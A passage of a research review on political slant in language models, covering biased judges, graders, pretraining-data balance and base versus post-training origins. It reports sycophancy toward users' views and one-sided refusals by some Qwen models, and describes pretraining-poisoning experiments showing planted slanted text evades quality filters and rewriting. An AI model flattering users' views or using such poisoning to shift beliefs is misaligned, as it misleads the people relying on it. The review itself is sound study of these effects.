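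Wording can also slant a supposedly neutral question. Many researchers fill templates such as "Write an essay about X" with a topic. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared such templates with more natural prompts written by Claude Opus 4.8, which people ranked as about as realistic as real users' prompts. The neutral climate template asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". When used to request information, it made GPT-5.4 mini's answers lean 1.63 points towards urgent climate action on a scale from -2 to +2, compared with 0.39 for the natural prompts.

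Across 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, the template answers averaged 0.48 points from neutral and the other answers averaged 0.07. Climate change and the war in Ukraine, where the template mentioned "the Russian invasion", accounted for 85% of the total gap, and the template made little difference on most other topics.

Chalkidis also found a different pattern of sycophancy from the one in the questionnaires. When users sought information or opinions, GPT-5.4 mini moved towards the views of those who favoured more immigration but stayed close to neutral with those who wanted less. In Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires, models moved mainly towards conservative users. The two studies used different models and cues, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that models accommodate users in full answers the same way they do in multiple-choice ones.

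### When the judge is slanted

Open-ended answers avoid the forced choice, but they have to be scored, and a biased judge gives neutral answers a score other than zero. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) gave three judge models a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced control answer. On a scale from -100 (fully right) to +100 (fully left), the average scores were 50.1, -62.3 and 15.5 respectively. A model as balanced as the third answer would therefore appear to lean 15.5 points left.

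Seven of the eight models tested scored between about 25 and 39 points to the left. Subtracting the control answer's 15.5 points leaves 9 to 23, so on this correction more than a third of the apparent lean would come from the scoring. The correction is crude, because the control answer may itself have leaned slightly left. The three judges scored it almost identically, but judges trained on similar text can share an error.

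A biased judge distorts directional drift less than it distorts a single score, because drift is the difference between two scores. If the judge places every text 0.15 too far left, the errors on the source and the output cancel. They don't cancel if the judge misplaces only neutral texts. Suppose it correctly scores left-leaning articles at -0.6 and right-leaning ones at +0.6, but scores neutral texts at -0.15. If a model turns every article into a perfectly neutral summary, the left group will seem to move by +0.45 and the right group by -0.75. The mean of the two shifts is -0.15, which looks like leftward drift even though the model only compressed both groups to the centre.

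Real models make errors of this kind. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. They also recognised 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. Studies of summaries therefore need both neutral and partisan texts among their controls.

Judges seem to agree more on which side a text takes than on how neutral it is. Chalkidis used three judges from different countries, and their agreement on the side was 0.91 for template answers and 0.82 for the others, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The four judges in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, who rated the neutrality of encyclopedia articles, reached about 0.4. Their scores were usually within a point of each other, but all four gave the same score to 34% of the Wikipedia articles and 14% of the Grokipedia ones. Part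 of the difference may be that encyclopedia articles vary less in neutrality than chatbot answers do in stance, since less variation lowers this statistic.

Researchers can check a judge's verdicts against human labels. *NewsBench* (2026) calibrates its neutrality judge on about 300 answers with expert-approved verdicts, then tests it on new answers. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) checks judges without human labels by adding spelling and punctuation errors to an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. These errors don't alter which side the answer supports, so any change in the verdict is the judge's mistake.

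### Two graders, two ideas of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired-prompt test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One pair, for example, concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the grader and applies three criteria:

- even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both answers
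- opposing perspectives, meaning caveats or counterarguments
- refusals to help with the request

The grade is based on the probability the grader assigns to its next token, not on a written verdict. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their developers' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's system prompt included an instruction to be even-handed, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of training.

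GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether a pair was even-handed for 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Most pairs pass, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreement. The graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed two kinds of pair that Claude failed: those where one answer was polite but said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, and those where one side got a clearly more persuasive answer. Neither grader needs to be politically slanted to produce this difference, since they gave different weight to the substance of an answer. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strict the grader's standard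 of even-handedness is.

A single bias score can also mix slanted wording with refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in descriptions of international conflicts and compares the answers. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially cut the two Qwen models' bias scores. A developer needs to know which problem a model has, because rewording answers won't fix one-sided refusals.

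### Slant in the eyes of readers

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). The raters compared anonymised answers head to head, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), so the company's name couldn't sway them. They made 180,126 assessments.

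On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, which advertises them as unbiased, had the second largest. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

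Perceived slant differs from drift because the raters had no source text to compare with the answer. Someone who reads only a summary of the debate on work visas can't tell that it left out the argument about rents. A centrist summary of a strongly conservative article may look neutral, although the stance has moved a long way. Conversely, Hall acknowledges that people may not see a factually correct answer as neutral. The questions also invited a position, such as whether to keep or abolish the death penalty, and a model that takes a side on them may not do so when it summarises someone else's argument.

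### Stated opinions and neutral tasks

Tests of other traits suggest that a model's answers about itself are a weak guide to its behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality. They also had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. The test scores didn't predict the behaviour. For sexism and racism, some correlations were negative, so models with better scores sometimes behaved worse.

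*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) compared two ways of ranking the values of eight open models, one based on questionnaires and one based on how likely each model was to produce various answers to everyday queries. Rankings from two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only about 0.3 with rankings from the everyday answers. The questionnaire items made it obvious which value they measured, and the models gave socially desirable responses. The statements in political tests are usually just as obvious about what they measure, so post-training could teach a model to answer them cautiously without changing which arguments it keeps in a summary.

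No study appears to have measured both a model's political opinions and the drift in its summaries or edits. Sakhawat et al. and Debevc et al. come closest, but they paired political questionnaires with labelling tasks, such as classifying news articles or detecting hate speech, in which the model doesn't rewrite anything.

Separate studies suggest that questionnaires and summarising tasks can show opposite leanings. Most of the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in Debevc and colleagues' study leaned left on the questionnaire, but most of the Gemma 3 models that Huang, Maab and Yamagishi tested leaned right when summarising balanced news. The scoring methods differ too much for this to prove a reversal, but the comparison doesn't support using one measure in place of the other.

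A single political score can also hide differences between issues. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write Swedish texts on 107 policy proposals before the 2026 election, collecting 148,302 responses. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but no model's distances to the parties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' stances depended on the issue and the task, and Grok differed from the others mainly on topics such as migration, crime and gender. A model could soften one side's case on climate and the other side's on crime and still show no drift on average.

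## How much of the slant comes from the pretraining data?

Pretraining data contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and the opinions in most models' answers also lean left. When researchers added slanted text to a model's pretraining, its answers changed, so the data is very likely one cause of the slant. The size of its effect is unknown because nobody has trained the same large model twice on differently balanced text. Almost all of this evidence concerns opinions and preferences in answers to direct questions, and none of it measures drift in summaries or edits.

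### The political balance of the data

Ceron and colleagues examined the training data of three open models: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. They chose models whose pretraining collections don't overlap, so that a skew in all three could not come from one shared dataset. Dolma 3, the main collection behind Olmo 3, is about four terabytes, too large to label in full, so they left out the code and mathematics, drew a random sample and kept the English documents. This gave them 473,837 documents from Dolma 3 and between about 145,000 and 224,000 from each of the other datasets.

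Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left, neutral or right. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label counted. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label counted.

| Dataset | Stage | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
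| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. The political documents in the post-training data were much more lopsided, with only 523 right-leaning documents in the SFT sample. For the preference data, counting documents doesn't measure the value gap between chosen and rejected answers.

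The labels contain errors in both directions. On human-labelled news articles, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and Ceron and colleagues conclude that they may have underestimated the left-leaning share. But their instructions to the models gave "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language and "death tax" as the right-leaning equivalent. Estate tax is the legal name, so a neutral document about inheritance law could be labelled left-leaning. About 94% of the documents in Dolma 3 are neutral, so if the models wrongly labelled just 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning, those would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total.

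Party names may also cause errors. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) found that language models judge a political statement partly by the party it is attributed to. Human coders showed this bias only with extreme parties, but the models also showed it with centre-left and centre-right parties.

To avoid relying on the classifier, Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from 94 of the most visited American news sites. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matched documents in Dolma 3, 85.9% in RefinedWeb and 79.9% in Dolmino 3. However, 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning, so a corpus with the same number of articles from every outlet would already be 79% left-leaning. The check supports a left skew in the news part of the data, but it also suggests that much of this skew comes from which outlets are popular online, and less from choices by the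 people who assembled the corpora.

### Matching stances in data and models

To compare data with models, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues. They counted support for a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society as left-leaning, and support for free-market economics, law and order, spending restraint and restrictive migration as right-leaning.

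GPT-5.4 mini decided whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the stance of a corpus is

(S − O) / (S + O).

In the Pile, for example, 1,061 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a score of +0.54. The Pile is nearly balanced on restricting migration, with 459 documents in favor and 533 opposed, or −0.07. The models' stances were measured by their agreement with 239 policy statements, each presented 2,160 times in 72 combinations of wording and instructions.

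The researchers then calculated how closely the eight scores for a model followed the eight scores for its data.

| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | Dolci SFT | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference tuning | Dolci DPO | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
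| Olmo 3 final version | Dolci DPO | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The correlations average 0.88, which suggests that models absorb the politics of their data, but each rests on only eight points, so the intervals are wide. Five of the seven rows come from versions of a single model, so they are not independent confirmations. Pythia's result is not significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers.

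A more serious problem is how the issues are coded. Any left-leaning source will tend to score above zero on the first four issues and below zero on the other four, so two such sources will correlate strongly even if neither has influenced the other. Based on the published counts, a hypothetical model that leaned left equally on all eight issues would correlate at 0.90 with the Pile and 0.91 with RefinedWeb. The second figure is higher than Falcon 2's actual 0.88.

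So the correlations mostly confirm that both the data and the models lean left. A closer link would require the models to lean furthest left on the issues where their data does. There is limited evidence of this from one of the eight issues, law and order, which has one of the weakest stances in the pretraining data and the weakest in most of the models.

Even a close match on every issue would not prove that the data caused the models' stances. All the corpora and all the models lean left, so a model would match even a corpus it had never seen. If the people who write on the web resemble the people who write and rate example answers, post-training alone could also produce the same lean. Whether the base model already has the lean is a separate question, which requires comparing models before and after SFT. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal".

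### Supreme Court cases

A study of legal disputes has a control that the eight-issue comparison lacks. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) used a survey that asked Americans which side they agreed with in 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered for each case. The researchers put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each. They also searched five pretraining corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how much each document supported the Court's decision.

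Two early Olmo models, the only ones in the study known to have trained on exactly the corpus examined, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with it. Both Olmo models and GPT-4o matched three of the corpora significantly more closely than they matched the survey respondents. A general left lean doesn't explain this, because it should have made the models match the Democrats in the survey about as well as they matched the corpora. The result for Llama 3 70B was less clear. Its correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference small enough to be chance.

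Compared with the eight-issue correlations, this is better evidence that models pick up specific positions from text. It is weaker evidence that they pick them up from their own training data, because six of the eight models correlated with all three corpora, including ones they had not trained on. The three corpora resemble one another, so the results don't show whether a model reflects its own data or the web in general. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, didn't significantly match either of the corpora closest to its own training data.

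The wording of the questions might also account for some of the match. If a case is summed up in a statement that sounds reasonable to almost anyone, Llama 3 70B might rate more documents as supporting it, and the models might agree with it more often, even if the documents had no effect on the models. Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models tested. Its ratings correlated with those of human annotators at 0.68, which is decent but leaves room for such errors.

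Xu and colleagues found no significant link between the Olmo models' answers and their post-training data, but this is weak evidence about which stage matters more. The SFT data had documents on only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference data on only 10.

### Adding slanted text

Experiments that change the pretraining text can show directly whether it causes the slant. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early one, using two small models that are now mainly of historical interest, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers continued pretraining each model on six collections of text: left, centre and right, each from news sites and from Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test.

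Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, so the content of the text mattered. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller. The Reddit collections moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and the news collections by 0.64, which is not much on a test this noisy.

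Feng and colleagues also built hate speech and misinformation detectors from versions of RoBERTa trained on the left- and right-leaning collections. The detectors were about equally accurate overall, but their performance differed depending on the group targeted and the source's political leaning. Detecting hate speech isn't a neutral writing task, but it also doesn't involve asking the model for its opinion. These results are the closest this research comes to showing that a slant in pretraining text affects ordinary work.

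*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger project that examines government influence rather than left-right slant. The researchers first measured how much Chinese state-coordinated news had reached CulturaX, a public training dataset. They looked for long stretches of wording shared between its 189 million Chinese-language documents and articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%.

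To test the effect, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose training data had included very little Chinese. They trained one version on news scripted by the government, another on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same years, and a third on general Chinese web text. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers about China with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

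After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said it was a democracy, while the one trained on general web text said it was an autocracy. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. The difference between scripted news and other Chinese news is the most useful result, because it rules out the explanation that any Chinese news would have had the same effect.

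The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining, because the model was trained on them last and later text tends to have more influence. The 80% figure also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

Commercial models show a pattern consistent with slant from pretraining data. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about politics in both Chinese and English, translated the answers, and had nine research assistants pick the more favourable one without knowing which language each came from. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, which is close to chance. The same model gave both answers, so a developer policy that applied to all languages can't explain the gap, although post-training that differed by language could. Another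 possible explanation is that ordinary Chinese writers may be kinder to their government than English-language writers are. To test this, the team compared 37 countries and found that the gap between answers in the national language and in English was larger where the press was less free. The team has since repeated the comparison on models current in 2026, with similar results.

### How much survives fine-tuning?

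These experiments added text to models that had already been pretrained. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, mixing small amounts of slanted text into the ordinary web data. The text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

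When slanted text made up 0.1% of the training data, this preference rose by about 19 percentage points (from 52.5% to 71.5% in the largest model). Model size made little difference at that share. At 0.001%, the preference rose by 3 points in the smallest model and 11 points in the largest, so bigger models may be more sensitive to rare text.

Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept 14%, or 2.6 points. If this trend continued to models hundreds of times larger, little of such a slant would reach users. But Graf and colleagues measured the probabilities of short sentences, and a preference that disappears from those could still affect word choice elsewhere. A slant in the base model can also come back through a reward model built on that base model.

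The slant in Waight and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, was still strong after fine-tuning. This could be because their slanted articles came at the end of pretraining, while Graf and colleagues spread theirs throughout. Waight and colleagues also fine-tuned in English but found the strongest effects in Chinese, so the fine-tuning may not have changed the relevant behaviour. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned and tested in the same language. Their result is probably the better guide for an English-speaking user of an English-centred model.

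Neither study shows how much the balance of ordinary political text matters. Graf and colleagues used only 40 slanted examples for each pair of companies, so at 0.1% of the training data, the largest model would have seen each one more than 20,000 times. The web has few direct comparisons of Boeing and Airbus but an enormous number of varied arguments for and against immigration, so changing a model's view of immigration would presumably take far more text.

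### What filtering changes

Developers don't design their web text filters to detect political slant, but the filters may still affect it. They seem to change its strength more than its direction. The four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another across the eight issues. The coding of the issues inflates this figure too, but the similarity is real for at least the Pile and RefinedWeb, which still correlate at 0.98 when every issue is recoded so that a positive score means left. Those two corpora lean left on the same issues and by similar amounts.

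The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated of the four datasets, have higher left-to-right ratios (2.55 and 2.27) than the two Olmo 3 datasets (1.77 and 1.66). The strength of the stance on free-market economics differs by roughly a factor of two between the less and more curated corpora, and there is also a significant difference on foreign policy. Overall, heavier curation goes with a milder skew, but it may not be the cause, because the corpora also differ in age and in the sites they draw on. Testing whether curation is the cause would require filtering the same raw text in several ways and measuring the slant each time.

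Finer comparisons show more differences between corpora. On the 32 Supreme Court cases, Xu and colleagues found that Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR closely resembled one another, while C4 and the Pile were less similar to them. Slant also varies between sources in the same corpus. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared the sentiment of C4 text mentioning "Jewish" and "Arab". The gap was 7.5% across the corpus, 4.5% in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. These figures concern ethnic bias in an old dataset, but they show why a filter that keeps more text from certain outlets can change a corpus's slant.

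Slanted text is hard to remove from pretraining data. Only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media came from a known government or news site. The rest repeated the wording on other sites, so blocking official sites would miss most of it. Graf and colleagues also found that standard quality filters treated pages with planted comments much like pages with ordinary ones. Some developers now use language models to rewrite text into cleaner training data, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived the rewriting.

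### Changing the mix

Balancing the number of left- and right-leaning documents would affect very little of the data. In Dolma 3, a developer could drop 1.67% of all documents, or repeat each right-leaning one 1.77 times on average. It is doubtful that this would make a model more neutral, because the two groups partly cover different topics. According to Ceron and colleagues, the left-leaning documents contain more about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones more about taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Repeating the right-leaning documents would add text about Christianity but few arguments against renewable energy, so a developer would have to balance the documents on each issue separately.

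Balancing a corpus by document count can also make it less accurate, for example if it included as many documents denying climate change as accepting it. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their data contains, and don't recommend equal numbers.

The main pretraining dataset for Olmo 2 had a left-to-right ratio of about 2.75, compared with 1.77 for Olmo 3, yet Ceron and colleagues describe the two generations' stances as very similar. This suggests that a moderate change in the ratio would not reverse a model's lean, but the generations differ in too many other ways for this to be a proper test. A proper test could train two models on the same text except for its political balance, then compare their stated opinions. Two models the size of Graf and colleagues' largest would be enough, and that model took about nine hours to train on four machines. Models that small would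 summarise poorly, so measuring the effect on drift would take a larger pair and more compute.

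## Is the slant already in the base model, or do example answers put it there?

The base model and the example answers used in fine-tuning both matter, but they affect different behaviour. The example answers have the most influence on whether a model takes a side when asked for an opinion, and on which side it takes. The base model has more influence on which political texts the finished model handles well, and perhaps on which biases emerge during fine-tuning. Studies that seem to contradict each other on this question have mostly measured different things. Almost all of them used direct questions, and only one, on translation, used a neutral task.

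### Seven models before and after post-training

The obvious way to find where a slant arises is to give the same test to a base model and the chat model its developer made from it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven pairs of open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Each test question describes an incident between two countries. For example, a military aircraft enters a neighbour's airspace and the neighbour shoots it down. One government blames a navigation error, and the other calls the flight deliberate. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent used 28 pairs of countries, presented each pair in both orders and varied which country was the aggressor. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers.

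The scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other, so 0 means no preference. The base model of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is odds of 0.86 to 1 (a 46% probability) and not significantly different from even. The chat model scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 (95%). The odds therefore rose about 21-fold. The abstract gives the shift as 18-fold, but that figure is the chat model's odds, not the increase from the base model.

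In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's home country. All three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. This is thin evidence for a general rule. If each model's direction were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (two-sided p = 0.125). A test that also counts the size of each shift gives a p of 0.032, but Qwen alone accounts for more than a third of the total shift. The model from the French company Mistral fits the rule by moving away from China, but it also disfavoured France when prompted in English.

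The results come from 31 of the 79 scenarios. Bladon and Bent also asked which country had acted less justifiably, and kept only the scenarios where the models usually switched their answer, as they should if the preference is real. A looser filter that kept 75 scenarios gave shifts in the same directions.

The answer format is a bigger worry. When the chat models explained their reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, or 2.3 to 1, and it picked China in only about half of its 60 answers. The table shows all four Chinese models. Negative numbers mean the model favoured the other country.

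| Model (developer) | Base | Chat | Chat, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |

In the last column, three of the four Chinese chat models lean against China. The base models were not tested this way, so the results can't show how post-training changed them. GLM's base model is also unusual, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its pretraining already included instruction data. But a forced choice of one letter is a poor guide to how strongly a model will favour a country when it writes.

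The preference doesn't depend on facts about real countries. Among invented ones, Qwen rated Zhaodong highest and Bretherland lowest. Telling Qwen to "answer as neutrally as possible", the closest the study comes to a neutral task, weakened the preference but didn't remove it. Qwen's odds of calling China's conduct more justified fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. The drop was smaller when Qwen was asked which country had acted less justifiably.

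The paper's title attributes the slant to humans, but the seven companies publish too little to show which part of post-training caused it. The study also cannot show whether the slant came from a deliberate policy or was a side effect of training for something else.

### Leanings that a test can miss

A base model may score near zero because it has no preference, or because the test doesn't reveal the preference it has. Six of the seven base models put at least 99% of their probability on the two permitted letters, so they answered in the right form. But a model that ignored the story and always favoured the letter A would also score zero once the researchers averaged the two answer orders. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden leanings.

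The paper's own figures contain a hint of slant in the base models. All seven became more favourable to China when the scenario was in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, the probability of all seven shifting in the same direction would be about 0.016, which makes this stronger evidence than the count behind the paper's main claim. Most of the shifts are small, and Claude translated the scenarios, so the translated wording may be responsible. But the pattern fits Waight and colleagues' evidence that pretraining on Chinese state news makes a model more favourable to China's government.

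*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a questionnaire that base models can answer. When the researchers gave the base versions of Llama 3.1 only a political question, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens. So they first showed the model 60 questions with the answers of one Swiss member of parliament, then had it predict the same person's answer to another question. They repeated this with the answers of 192 members.

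Haller and colleagues report bias as the average prediction minus the members' real answers. Adding the real answers back gives the average prediction, shown here for two of the seven statements they tested.

| Statement | Members who agreed | 8B base | 8B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is best for a child if one parent stays at home | 30% | 48% | 1% | 51% | 3% |
| Digitalisation offers far more opportunities than risks | 89% | 62% | 16% | 65% | 90% |

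The predictions on stay-at-home parents suggest that the base models were undecided and the chat models almost always answered no. This is a simpler account than Haller and colleagues' description of a bias flipping from positive to negative, and it agrees with Bladon and Bent's finding that post-training turns near-indifference into a firm answer. The firm answers don't form an ideology, though, because the two chat models gave different answers on digitalisation, and the Llama models showed no consistent liberal or conservative lean across all seven statements.

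Researchers can also look for hidden leanings in a model's internal activations. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined biases in which a hint in the prompt changes the answer. Base models almost never followed the hints, and their activations were little help in predicting how the chat models would respond. In one check on four model families, a classifier using the base activations scored between 0.52 and 0.61, where 0.50 is guessing. The base models seem to have had little hidden bias, at least of this kind. The result may not extend to political slant, because base models have had little practice responding to users but have been trained on a great deal of text about political topics such as immigration.

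### Evidence for the base model

A measure that doesn't involve asking models questions suggests that the slant comes from pretraining. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, used the probabilities models give to each next token to measure how well they predict the texts of different parties. This works the same way on base and chat models. In Portuguese parliamentary debates, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B needed an average of 521 bits to encode a text from the Socialist Party and 592 bits for one from the far-right party Chega, where more bits mean the text was harder to predict. After post-training, the figures were 547 and 619, so the gap barely changed, from 71 bits to 72.

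Across the models tested, a party's score before post-training almost perfectly predicted its score afterwards, with a correlation of up to 0.99. When Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties in ten languages, nationalist parties came last in every model and social democrats came first in nearly all. But conservative parties ranked above socialist and other left-wing parties, so the pattern is not simply a left-wing one.

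Part of this stability comes from the method. How hard a text is to predict depends heavily on its vocabulary and subject, and post-training is unlikely to change the effect of either much. A nationalist speech, for example, may be harder to predict because it uses rarer words, whatever the model's politics. But Lerner and Yvon also found that the chat model tended to produce worse translations for parties whose texts were harder for the base model to predict. Pretraining can therefore affect a neutral task like translation, where nobody has asked for an opinion. However, a bad translation can distort a speech in any direction, so this difference in quality doesn't establish a drift toward one side.

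Ceron and colleagues found that stances in models match those in their training data, but the pretraining and post-training data lean the same way, so we can't tell from this match which stage is responsible. To separate the two influences, researchers can train different base models on the same examples. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Each dataset was part of one model's usual training recipe. They trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and tested the results for 32 cognitive biases.

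These biases are errors of judgement unrelated to politics. A test for anchoring, for instance, uses two versions of a question. One asks how large an allocation to make, and the other first asks whether it will be more than 74%. A model has the bias if it gives a higher answer after seeing the irrelevant number.

Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are tight and well separated. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by base, 0.028 by dataset, and 0.014 at random. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped considerably. In a finer comparison using individual scenarios, the scores were 0.066 by base and 0.034 by dataset. Both were statistically significant, so the instruction data also had an effect. The base model also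 mattered more than the instruction data in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

The experiment can't show what in pretraining is responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. But it does show that comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can mislead us about where a bias comes from. On one measure of belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable), both base models scored close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 +0.50. From these scores alone, we would attribute the whole bias to fine-tuning. But when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most of the models were still biased in the same direction as their base model had been after its usual fine-tuning.

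Qwen's preference for China could have a similar origin. Training the Qwen base model on a Western collection of example answers would help test this. If the preference still appeared, Alibaba's example answers could not be its only source.

### The same base model with different example answers

Such a swap has a very different result for political stance. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat or Alpaca. They saved copies of each model during training and had each copy answer 550 questions on 11 topics, five times per question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

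They describe the changes with two measures. Drift magnitude is the average probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its average probability at the start. For example, if the probability of a neutral answer went from 0.40 to 0.78, the magnitude would be +0.38. Drift time is the share of the training steps a stance takes for its probability to come within the margin of error of the highest or lowest value it reaches. A drift time of 0.5 would mean the change was complete halfway through.

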